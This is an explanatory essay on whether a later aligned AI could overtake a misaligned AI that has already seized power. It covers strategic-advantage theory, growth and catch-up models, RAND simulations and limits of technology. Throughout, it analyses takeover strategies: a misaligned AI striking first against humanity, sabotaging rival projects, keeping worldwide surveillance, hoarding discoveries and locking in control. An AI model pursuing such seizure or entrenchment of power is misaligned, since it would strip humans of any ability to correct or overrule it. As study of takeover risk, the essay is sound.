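# Could a later aligned AI dislodge an entrenched misaligned one?

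## What situation is meant, and who could challenge an entrenched AI?

A misaligned artificial intelligence is, roughly, one that pursues aims humans would not endorse. Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk concerns how to avoid building such a system or how to stop it from taking power. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI has already gained a commanding position, and one or more AIs that share human aims appear later. Could they still dislodge it? If not, could they hold some territory and computers of their own, or bargain for a share of the future?

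The answer determines whether a takeover has to be permanent. If a later, aligned system would have a fair chance, it makes sense to prepare for the aftermath, for instance by storing earlier AI systems offline. If it would have no chance, all effort should go into preventing a takeover. Nobody has observed such a contest, so the evidence consists of models, historical analogies and the behavior of present-day systems, all on a far smaller scale.

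### The terms

An AI system is aligned if it pursues aims that humans would endorse, and misaligned otherwise. A system that runs a power grid is aligned if it supplies electricity reliably and lets its operators switch it off, but misaligned if it secretly diverts electricity to its own computers. Some experts use a narrower definition. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a speaker from RAND, an American policy research institute, who described a misaligned system as one that acts in ways "inconsistent with the intentions of its human designers or operators". An AI that faithfully helped its designers subjugate everyone else would count as aligned under that definition, so the broader one is better suited to a contest over the whole world.

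The incumbent is the misaligned system, or group of systems acting together, that already holds a commanding position. The challenger is an aligned system, or a coalition of them, that becomes capable only after the incumbent is established. Suppose copies of one misaligned model ran most of the world's data centers, and a surviving government laboratory trained an aligned model two years later. The copies together would be the incumbent, and the laboratory's model would be the challenger.

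In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

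Historical examples are contestable. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of the concept, and one participant offered the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much to accidental epidemics and to the many local rebels who joined them. Participants also disagreed about 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Both disputes are as much about the weaker side's condition as about the stronger side's weapons.

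*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might confer such power, proposes a more workable test. An actor has the advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to develop, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The early Cold War shows why willingness belongs in the test. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war. President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The Soviet Union then acquired bombers and eventually missiles, and the opportunity dwindled.

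On this definition, no challenger can overtake an incumbent that has a decisive strategic advantage and keeps using it, because that advantage is the power to hold challengers back. The definition leaves open whether a commanding position amounts to such an advantage and how long the advantage lasts.

An actor that used it fully would create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom allows for an enormous variety of agents within a singleton, each with its own goals.

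The offense-defense balance, finally, is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. If a network that costs $1 million to secure takes $10 million to break into, the balance favors defense by ten to one. With disease, the balance may favor offense. Infecting people might be intrinsically much easier than curing them, according to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, an explainer on AI safety. A balance that favors defense makes an incumbent harder to dislodge, but it also helps a challenger that only wants to keep a refuge, because that challenger is defending.

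### Three degrees of entrenchment

"Commanding position" covers a wide range, from a system at large, through a dominant system, to a singleton. A challenger with good prospects against the first might have none against the last.

A system at large (the first degree) has escaped human control but holds only a small share of the world's resources. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency" dealt with such a case. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security and first faced a global cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives, which were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide and undermining economies and militaries. RAND's staff wrote the scenario, so the exercise is evidence about human reactions but not much evidence of what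 an AI could do.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might show itself while still weak. It could expect its developers to delete it and prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It could want something well short of world control, or it could misjudge its own strength. Such an AI could be considerably weaker than the rest of the world. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that if AI made the project a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output.

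A dominant system (the second degree) is stronger than any other actor, but some independent states, laboratories or computers remain outside its control. Its most pressing task is to keep them from catching up. AI safety writers have mostly discussed the case where an aligned AI does this to unaligned rivals, which they call a pivotal act. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* describes the first aligned AI taking a drastic step, such as melting all GPUs (the chips on which AI models run), so that nobody can ever build an unaligned one. A misaligned incumbent would have the same reason to act against aligned latecomers.

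If AI progress is gradual, a leading AI may not be able to take complete control. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, it would have to rely on conventional methods. It would hack existing projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also argues that if AI systems take months or years to become strongly superhuman, several projects may advance side by side without any of them gaining a massive lead. Both works mainly discuss human-directed projects, but a misaligned leader would face the same difficulties. A misaligned AI could therefore be dominant for some time without complete control, and this is the situation in which it is least clear whether a challenger could dislodge it.

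A singleton (the third degree) has no independent rival left. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when a single state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and more successful societies serve as models for reform. He argues that none of these would operate in a bad singleton. He adds that a singleton might stay stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Other writers call this permanent stability lock-in.

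An incumbent can become more entrenched, perhaps quickly. Christiano described how a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if an asset it held, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became the most important one. He thought this was not too likely, but if it happened, people who began building a challenger to fight a system at large could face a singleton by the time they finished.

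### Where a challenger could come from

There are four plausible sources, and the incumbent's degree of control decides which of them remain.

| Source of the challenger | Against a system at large | Against a dominant system | Against a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory or state | Many, with most of the world's resources | A few, under surveillance and sabotage | None, by definition |
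| Preserved earlier model | Stored copies, with ample computers to run them | Stored copies, if their holders can find enough computers | Only a copy that the incumbent overlooked or chose to keep |
| Hidden project | Possible, but secrecy is seldom necessary | Possible, and perhaps the safest way to build | Possible only through a gap in the incumbent's surveillance |
| Breakaway part of the incumbent | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless internal controls are complete |

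While the incumbent is loose but not yet in control, people can still build a system to counter it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the globe, which are disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialized "tool AI". Only tool AI comes close to being a challenger, and its abilities are limited. A narrow program that does little except act against the rogue system may not need broad aims of its own, which could make it easier to trust than a general-purpose AI. But it would also be less useful once the incumbent had armies and factories.

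A preserved earlier model already exists, so someone needs only the stored file and the computers to run it. But it would probably be less capable than the incumbent, so either its keepers or the model itself would have to improve it quickly, and perhaps in hiding. A hidden project faces the same pressure with even less to start from.

The breakaway part could be a group of copies that comes to pursue other goals, or a successor system that the incumbent designed badly. Control over everything outside itself does not protect a singleton against this. For humans, however, it is the least promising of the four sources, because a system that breaks with a misaligned incumbent may still have goals that people would not endorse.

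### Would the challenger be aligned?

The discussion so far has assumed that an aligned challenger exists, and there are two serious doubts about that. The more basic one is that nobody may know how to build an aligned system powerful enough. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* concedes that reliable methods for this do not currently exist. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website by AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further. It dismisses as "pretty crazy" the hope that people who cannot make AIs want good things could benefit by pitting several such AIs against each other. A misaligned rival might well weaken the incumbent, but if it won, one misaligned ruler would only have replaced another.

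The second doubt is the homogeneity argument, which holds that AIs of the same period tend to be aligned or misaligned together because their builders use similar methods. It starts from the premise that training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever has trained one can therefore deploy many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to license the model than to train their own. Some, such as a government that distrusts a foreign supplier, will insist on their own system, but a failed training run is very expensive, so they will copy the methods that have already worked. Developers then use the first advanced model to help build its successors, which tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment. By the time training becomes cheap enough for builders who take more risks with untried methods, their systems will lag too far behind the leading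 ones to matter. If every step holds, the potential challengers to a misaligned incumbent will be misaligned too.

Critics of the argument ask what is supposed to be similar. Two companies can use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further for particular uses) on very different data, and alignment may depend on that later stage. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model only directs it to a task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. Present evidence does not settle the dispute, which concerns systems more capable than any whose goals researchers can reliably inspect. Competitors may also differ in how much they spend on alignment. A careless first builder and a careful second one would produce a misaligned AI followed by an aligned one, which the argument rules out.

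The most important reply to the homogeneity argument is that builders of a later AI can learn from the first system's failure. The argument assumes that cautious organizations copy the first system because it seems to work, and they would lose that reason if it openly tried to seize power. But builders could know that one method failed without knowing which would succeed. And if the misaligned systems wait until they can all act together and win, builders will learn of the failure too late to act on it.

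The strength of the premise therefore depends on the degree of entrenchment. If the misaligned system were at large, many independent builders would have seen the failure and could try something else. If it were dominant, fewer builders would remain, and they would have less time and fewer computers for experiments. If it were a singleton, a challenger would most likely be an old model from the same line or a part of the incumbent itself. Homogeneity is most plausible among such closely related systems, unless the old model predates the flaw.

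People who accept that aligned and misaligned AIs could coexist still disagree widely about the outcome. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has suggested that more powerful defensive AIs could counter harmful ones, which assumes that the defenders are ahead. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects good AIs to fail in many scenarios. If Anyone Builds It's *A Closer Look at Before and After* argues that there is no second attempt once a misaligned AI is able to kill everyone. Others think the outcome depends mainly on whether an aligned side could copy any strategy open to a misaligned one (the strategy-stealing assumption), or on the gap in resources, because the first side to expand might gain so many that even a rival with equal technology could not challenge it.

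## Does a head start in self-improvement grow or fade?

A challenger starts months or years behind the incumbent. How much this delay matters depends on how fast both sides improve and whether the challenger can learn from the incumbent.

### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Suppose both sides improve along the same path and the challenger starts L years later. If capability grows exponentially at rate g, the incumbent is always e^(gL) times as capable as the challenger. The ratio stays constant because both sides multiply their capability by the same factor every year, and its size depends on how many doublings fit into the delay. A one-year head start is worth a factor of 8 (three doublings) if capability doubles every four months, but only about 1.4 if it doubles every two years.

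Capability here means a measurable quantity such as effective computing power, which combines the power of the chips with the efficiency of the software. Nobody knows how much a given ratio of capability between two AIs would help the stronger one win a conflict. An AI with 8 times its rival's effective computing power might win easily, or it might be only slightly better at planning.

Growth could be faster than exponential during an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Each improvement then shortens the wait for the next, and the ratio of the incumbent's capability to the challenger's grows even though the delay between them stays the same. Suppose capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some date. Ten years before that date, an incumbent with a one-year head start is 1.1 times as capable as the challenger. One year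 before, it is twice as capable, and five weeks before, about 11 times. Real capability cannot become infinite, so growth can follow such a curve only for a while. If good ideas become harder to find and growth drops below exponential, the ratio shrinks.

So far the challenger has learned nothing from the incumbent. Suppose now that it can copy some of what the incumbent does, and that copying is easier the further behind it is. Let D be the gap between the two sides, measured as the natural logarithm of the capability ratio. Without copying, the incumbent's log-capability would grow by 1 unit a year more than the challenger's. Copying closes the gap at a rate of 2 a year, so the yearly change in the gap is

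1 − 2D.

The gap stops changing when D is 0.5, a capability ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65, whatever the original head start. An incumbent that began 20 times as capable would be 2.3 times as capable after one year and 1.7 times after two. In general, D settles at the incumbent's growth advantage divided by the catch-up rate. If the incumbent cut that rate from 2 to 0.2, D would settle at 5, a ratio of almost 150. If it stopped all copying, the gap would keep growing.

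### RAND's model of a compounding lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines what else might outweigh catch-up. The report considers two rival economic blocs after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the tasks humans can). A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead reinforces itself to the point that no policy available to the other bloc can restore the balance.

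The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it in the economy, and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps reinforce one another because better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, knowledge spreads to the follower, markets saturate and rivals build their own chip factories, which all tend to close the gaps.

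When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the contest. If x is the quality gap and z the deployment gap, then

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

A gap with a negative λ tends to close by itself. β measures how much the AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much use increases as the AI improves. The lead fades only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ; otherwise, it compounds.

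An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λx, where better AI directly speeds up the leader's research. Since λz is always negative in Sytsma's model, a positive λx violates the second condition whatever the other values are. But a lead can also compound without an intelligence explosion. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but it compounds if both are 0.3, because their product is then 0.09. In the second case the lead compounds even though each gap would close if the other did not add to it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

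A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can run, but a richer leader can buy more chips. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the follower cannot afford enough chips to catch up. If μ is the strength of this reinvestment and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, the lead can compound when β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). With both λs at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.02, so a β of 0.5 is large enough for the lead to compound, but a β of 0.1 is not.

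Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities. The initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Initial advantage | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
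| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. Nearly all the others followed the hardware route, and only two relied on the flywheel alone. In Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three years.

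Most of the divergence in the table comes from the range Sytsma chose for λx, so these percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in five draws out of eight, and any positive value makes the lead compound. The upper end of the range rests on an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. To convert this into a value for λx, Sytsma assumed that half of software progress counts toward the overall quality of a bloc's technology, and that only a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have imitated it. β and ρ have no historical precedent.

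A compounding lead can also be small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap grew, as in the copying example above, the gap would end up very large but finite.

The most relevant result for a challenger comes from runs in which Sytsma let the follower react once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's chips and slowing its research. At full strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 percent of those with one. Weaker measures taken earlier tended to do better than stronger ones taken later. The follower in these runs is an entire economic bloc, and a hidden laboratory would have much less power to restrict anyone's chips. But the model covers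 income, not military power, and leaves out loss of control over AI, so it does not show whether a poor challenger could win by other means.

### Can a leader hoard its discoveries?

A leader may also stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued that this could give a single project a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others during or after the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

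Kokotajlo argued that a project that hoards its discoveries can extend its lead even though the rest of the world makes more discoveries than it does. The project can use its own discoveries as well as everything that others publish, so it has more to work with than any single rival, makes new discoveries faster and adds them to its hoard.

Critics objected that a company that refuses to sell its technology should fall behind one that sells it and spends the revenue on more research. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can live on investors' money for years. The critics answered that in an economy growing that fast, a backer who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem for companies, but pointed out that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project. The two sides disagreed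 less about states than they had thought. Christiano, one of the critics, agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

Kokotajlo (2021) then withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. As far as he could tell, none of the critics had noticed this mistake. If a rival makes 30 discoveries a year, a project that is 90 discoveries ahead has a lead of three years. If everyone's pace increases tenfold, the same 90 discoveries give it a lead of less than four months.

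Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The leading project's lead in time stays constant in the same way if every project keeps its ideas to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, that research speeds up both projects and the lead in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

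His correction helps a challenger only while most progress is public. If an incumbent did most of the world's research and published none of it, the challenger would lose that help. A challenger with fewer chips would also improve more slowly. If the incumbent's capability doubled every four months and the challenger's every eight, the ratio between them would double every eight months. The challenger could not catch up through its own research at those rates, so it would have to copy the incumbent or wait for the incumbent's growth to slow.

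### Leads and lags among present models

The only available evidence on how long such leads last comes from today's AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into one index of AI capabilities. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models typically keeping it for about seven weeks.

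Such frequent changes show that several companies are nearly level, but not that a company far behind can catch up. The best open-weight model is a better comparison for a challenger, because people might well have to build the challenger from a model that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

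How far models lag behind the leaders varies by model and skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, which would matter more in a conflict than most skills, the best open model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, in Epoch AI's data.

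The true lags are probably longer, because companies do not always release their best models. But followers have stayed within months of the leaders for years, even as the leaders improved rapidly. That fits a constant time lag, or a follower that learns by copying, much better than a runaway lead.

It may be too early for a runaway lead, however, because AI research still depends on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the company's own measurements, and success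 on separate tasks does not show how much faster research as a whole has become. But the share of work that agents can do alone is rising quickly, so the feedback could soon be much stronger than it was when Epoch AI collected its data.

Human companies are also unusually easy to copy. Their researchers publish papers and move to rivals, and anyone can pay to use their models. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that open-weight models lagged by three to six months in September. It expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind as American companies defend themselves against distillation and Washington restricts access to rented chips. The nine months is a forecast, and the two measures came at about the same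 time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Still, if companies that sell their models can slow their imitators this much, an incumbent that sells nothing could probably slow them far more.

Such an incumbent would have no employees to resign and no need for paying customers. Spying might not make up for this. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. A challenger would at least have whatever people had published or downloaded before the takeover, and it could learn from the incumbent's visible achievements which technologies are possible. The catch-up rate would therefore be above zero, but the short lags between present companies are a poor guide to its size.

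### Would a successful first strike be permanent?

An AI that could defeat humanity by striking first might still be unable to stop every later rival. Two AIs might each be able to win if they attacked first, in which case neither could count on suppressing the other.

Beating humans is also easier than suppressing a later superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Humans think slowly, cannot copy themselves and might not expect an attack. A superintelligence would not have these weaknesses. The weapon that defeated humanity might also be useless against it, since an engineered virus, for example, could kill most people without damaging any computers.

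The tasks also differ in how long the AI has to keep succeeding. A first strike has to work once, at a moment the attacker chooses, while suppression has to work for as long as anyone could build a rival. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a dangerous rival escaped the incumbent's control, the chance of getting through a century without an escape would be only 37 percent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it would be about 90 percent over a century but 37 percent over a thousand years.

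However, the incumbent does not need to defeat a superintelligence if it can prevent one from appearing. Destroying a half-built data center is much easier than fighting the AI that would have run there. If the first strike killed nearly everyone, there might be nobody left to build the data center. The incumbent would also become better at suppression as it gained factories and surveillance, so the yearly risk of a rival escaping would fall. If that risk began at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the chance that no rival ever escaped would be about 86 percent.

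The argument that an AI that strikes first will stay in power permanently is therefore weakest right after the takeover, especially if the incumbent won narrowly and left many people and computers beyond its reach. If it needed three years to establish worldwide surveillance, a surviving project that could build a comparable AI in two years would finish in time, but the incumbent would probably find a project that needed four years before it finished.

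## Would a latecomer catch up once technology reaches its limits?

If there is a limit to how good AI and other technologies can become, a challenger can keep improving after the incumbent has reached that limit. The incumbent's lead in knowledge would then shrink toward zero, however long its head start.

### Technological maturity

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "technological maturity" for the hypothetical point at which a society has invented every major technology. He expects change to slow well before then, as fewer inventions remain.

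Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to think that a civilization would reach the limits of technology. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that unless research effectively ceases, it will eventually provide every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, the order of research makes no difference in the long run, because a neglected technology will still be developed, either by an indirect route or once better instruments and theories have made the direct route take very little effort. Bostrom concedes that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or researchers might never develop a technology that was within their reach.

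Bostrom was writing about civilization as a whole, and the convergence argument applies the same idea to two rivals. If there is a best way to do something and both sides keep working on it, both should end up close to it, whoever started first. For example, any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, needs about 19 million. Later work could hardly improve on that, so a beginner who learns merge sort today is almost level with experts on this measure.

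Each rival has to keep up its own research, though, and an incumbent that shuts down the challenger's laboratories can reach the limits of technology alone. Some discoveries may also require experiments so large that only the incumbent has the resources to run them, in which case the challenger's technology would level off below the incumbent's.

### A worked example

Suppose that capability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve,

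1 / (1 + e^(−2t)),

where t is the time in years and 1 is the ceiling. The incumbent is halfway to the ceiling at t = 0, and the challenger follows the same curve one year later.

| t (years) | Incumbent | Challenger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 1.002 |

At first, growth is almost exponential and the ratio is nearly constant. The ratio falls as the incumbent approaches the ceiling and drops below 2 about ten months after the halfway point.

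The ratio of the incumbent's capability to the challenger's is highest when the incumbent is least capable. At t = −2, the incumbent is 7.3 times as capable as the challenger but has less than 2 percent of the maximum possible capability, which may not be enough to find and destroy anyone. The absolute difference is greatest at t = 0.5, when the incumbent has 73 percent of the maximum and the challenger has 27 percent. Which moment is more dangerous for the challenger depends on what the incumbent needs to be able to do.

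The advantage from a longer head start also disappears eventually, but it gives the incumbent more time. If the challenger were five years behind, the incumbent would be about 400 times as capable at t = 2 and still 8 times as capable at t = 4. The ratio would not fall to 1.02 until t = 7.

### How far away are the limits?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much AI could still improve before it reached effective physical limits, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective computing power. The research organization Forethought gives the calculations in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it calls a rough research note.

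| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Main delay at present |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | about three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | about 6 | many months to bring new designs into factories and produce enough chips |
| Chip production | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy | years to build new factories |

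The software estimate starts from the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations, while Forethought assumes that training an AI to the level of top human experts would take about 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut training computation by five orders of magnitude. The brain is probably far from the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searches blindly, and biology limits how a brain can be built. Allowing for this adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15.

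Energy use limits how far chips can improve. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetic operation, an ideal chip that erases information as it computes could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, which leaves room for between six and seven orders of magnitude of improvement. Current chip technology could deliver only about two of these. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

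The estimate for chip production is also based on energy. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity at the time, and Forethought thinks that share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

These estimates are not equally reliable. Physicists know how much energy the sun emits, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the best possible learning algorithm. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has taken over all AI research. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of ten billion, which the paper calls "a massive remaining uncertainty". All these figures also leave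 out regulation and other human constraints, which could stop progress much earlier. Such a plateau would help a challenger as much as a physical limit would, but only if it also held back the incumbent.

### How long would convergence take?

Progress could start to slow long before software reached its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's model uses a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Their central estimate for the starting value is 1.2, so r would fall below 1 one-sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude away, progress would stop accelerating after two orders of magnitude. Each doubling would then take longer than the one before,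 so a one-year delay would amount to fewer and fewer doublings. But if r started at 3.6, the top of their range, progress would accelerate for almost three-quarters of the way.

Effective computing power for AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. If both sides kept that pace, they would take 18 years to exhaust the 18 orders of magnitude of improvement in software and chip technology, and an incumbent one year ahead would have a tenfold advantage for nearly all of that time. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase with one generational jump, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a tenfold advantage is worth about a third of a generation.

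The gap could be much wider during an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that one driven by software would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. An incumbent that went through such a year before the challenger did would be at least a thousand times ahead in the first case and ten billion times ahead in the second. Drawing on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed.

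At the theoretical maximum that Davidson and colleagues consider, effective computing power would double every day or so. Gaining 18 orders of magnitude would then take about two months, so an incumbent with a one-year head start would reach the ceiling before the challenger had begun. The challenger could in principle climb just as fast afterwards, if it had the equipment and nobody stopped it.

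Technology outside AI may take longer to reach its limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, but doubts that many brilliant AI workers would be enough to produce radical new technologies within a couple of years. If Epoch AI is right, the two sides could have equally good software for years while the incumbent stayed ahead in weapons and factories.

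### What would not converge

The convergence argument covers algorithms, chip designs and the principles of weapons, which a latecomer can rediscover, but not resources that one side can hold only if the other does not, such as territory, energy and stocks of machines.

At maturity, both sides have equally good software and chips, so their effective computing power differs only because one has more chips. Suppose the incumbent in the worked example also had 1,000 times as many chips as the challenger. Its total advantage would be about 7,300 to 1 at t = −2 and still about 1,002 to 1 at t = 4. Convergence would have removed the part of the advantage that came from the head start in research, but left the much larger part that came from the chips. The remaining advantage is the resource ratio, the incumbent's usable resources divided by the challenger's.

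A limit on chip production would not make the two sides equal either. It caps the total energy they divide between them, and an incumbent with 99.9 percent of it would have 999 times as much as the challenger. Similarly, both sides might know how to build the best possible missile, but only a side with materials and factories could build a million of them.

The two sides' knowledge of each other would not converge either, because neither could work out from physics where its rival keeps its copies, which programs it runs or what it plans to do. This could favor a small challenger, since a few hidden computers are harder to find than the entrenched AI's power plants and factories.

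### Acting before the gap closes

An incumbent's technological lead is temporary, but before a challenger catches up, the incumbent can use that lead to destroy rivals or take resources that it will keep. MacAskill argues that during an intelligence explosion, even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage.

He also describes how temporary power can become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If it kept doubling its term, 17 terms would cover more than a million years. MacAskill has human leaders in mind, but a misaligned AI could follow the same strategy, and it would not grow old. However, the argument depends on each term being as secure as the last, despite being twice as long.

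The incumbent can attack while the gap is wide only if it finds the challenger in time. In the worked example, the ratio falls below 2 a little under three years after t = −2, so a challenger that went undetected for that long would have survived the worst of the mismatch. It may not be able to hide for that long, and hiding would slow it down, because a project that runs on a few inconspicuous computers cannot follow the same curve as one with the world's data centers. It could perhaps perfect its algorithms in secret, but it could not easily test new chips or weapons.

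Even without finding a hidden challenger, the incumbent can also use its lead to occupy the land, power plants and chip factories that any challenger would need. A hidden project might then emerge with software as good as the incumbent's but almost nothing to run it on. The reply about detection is therefore a much better argument that a challenger could survive than that it could win.

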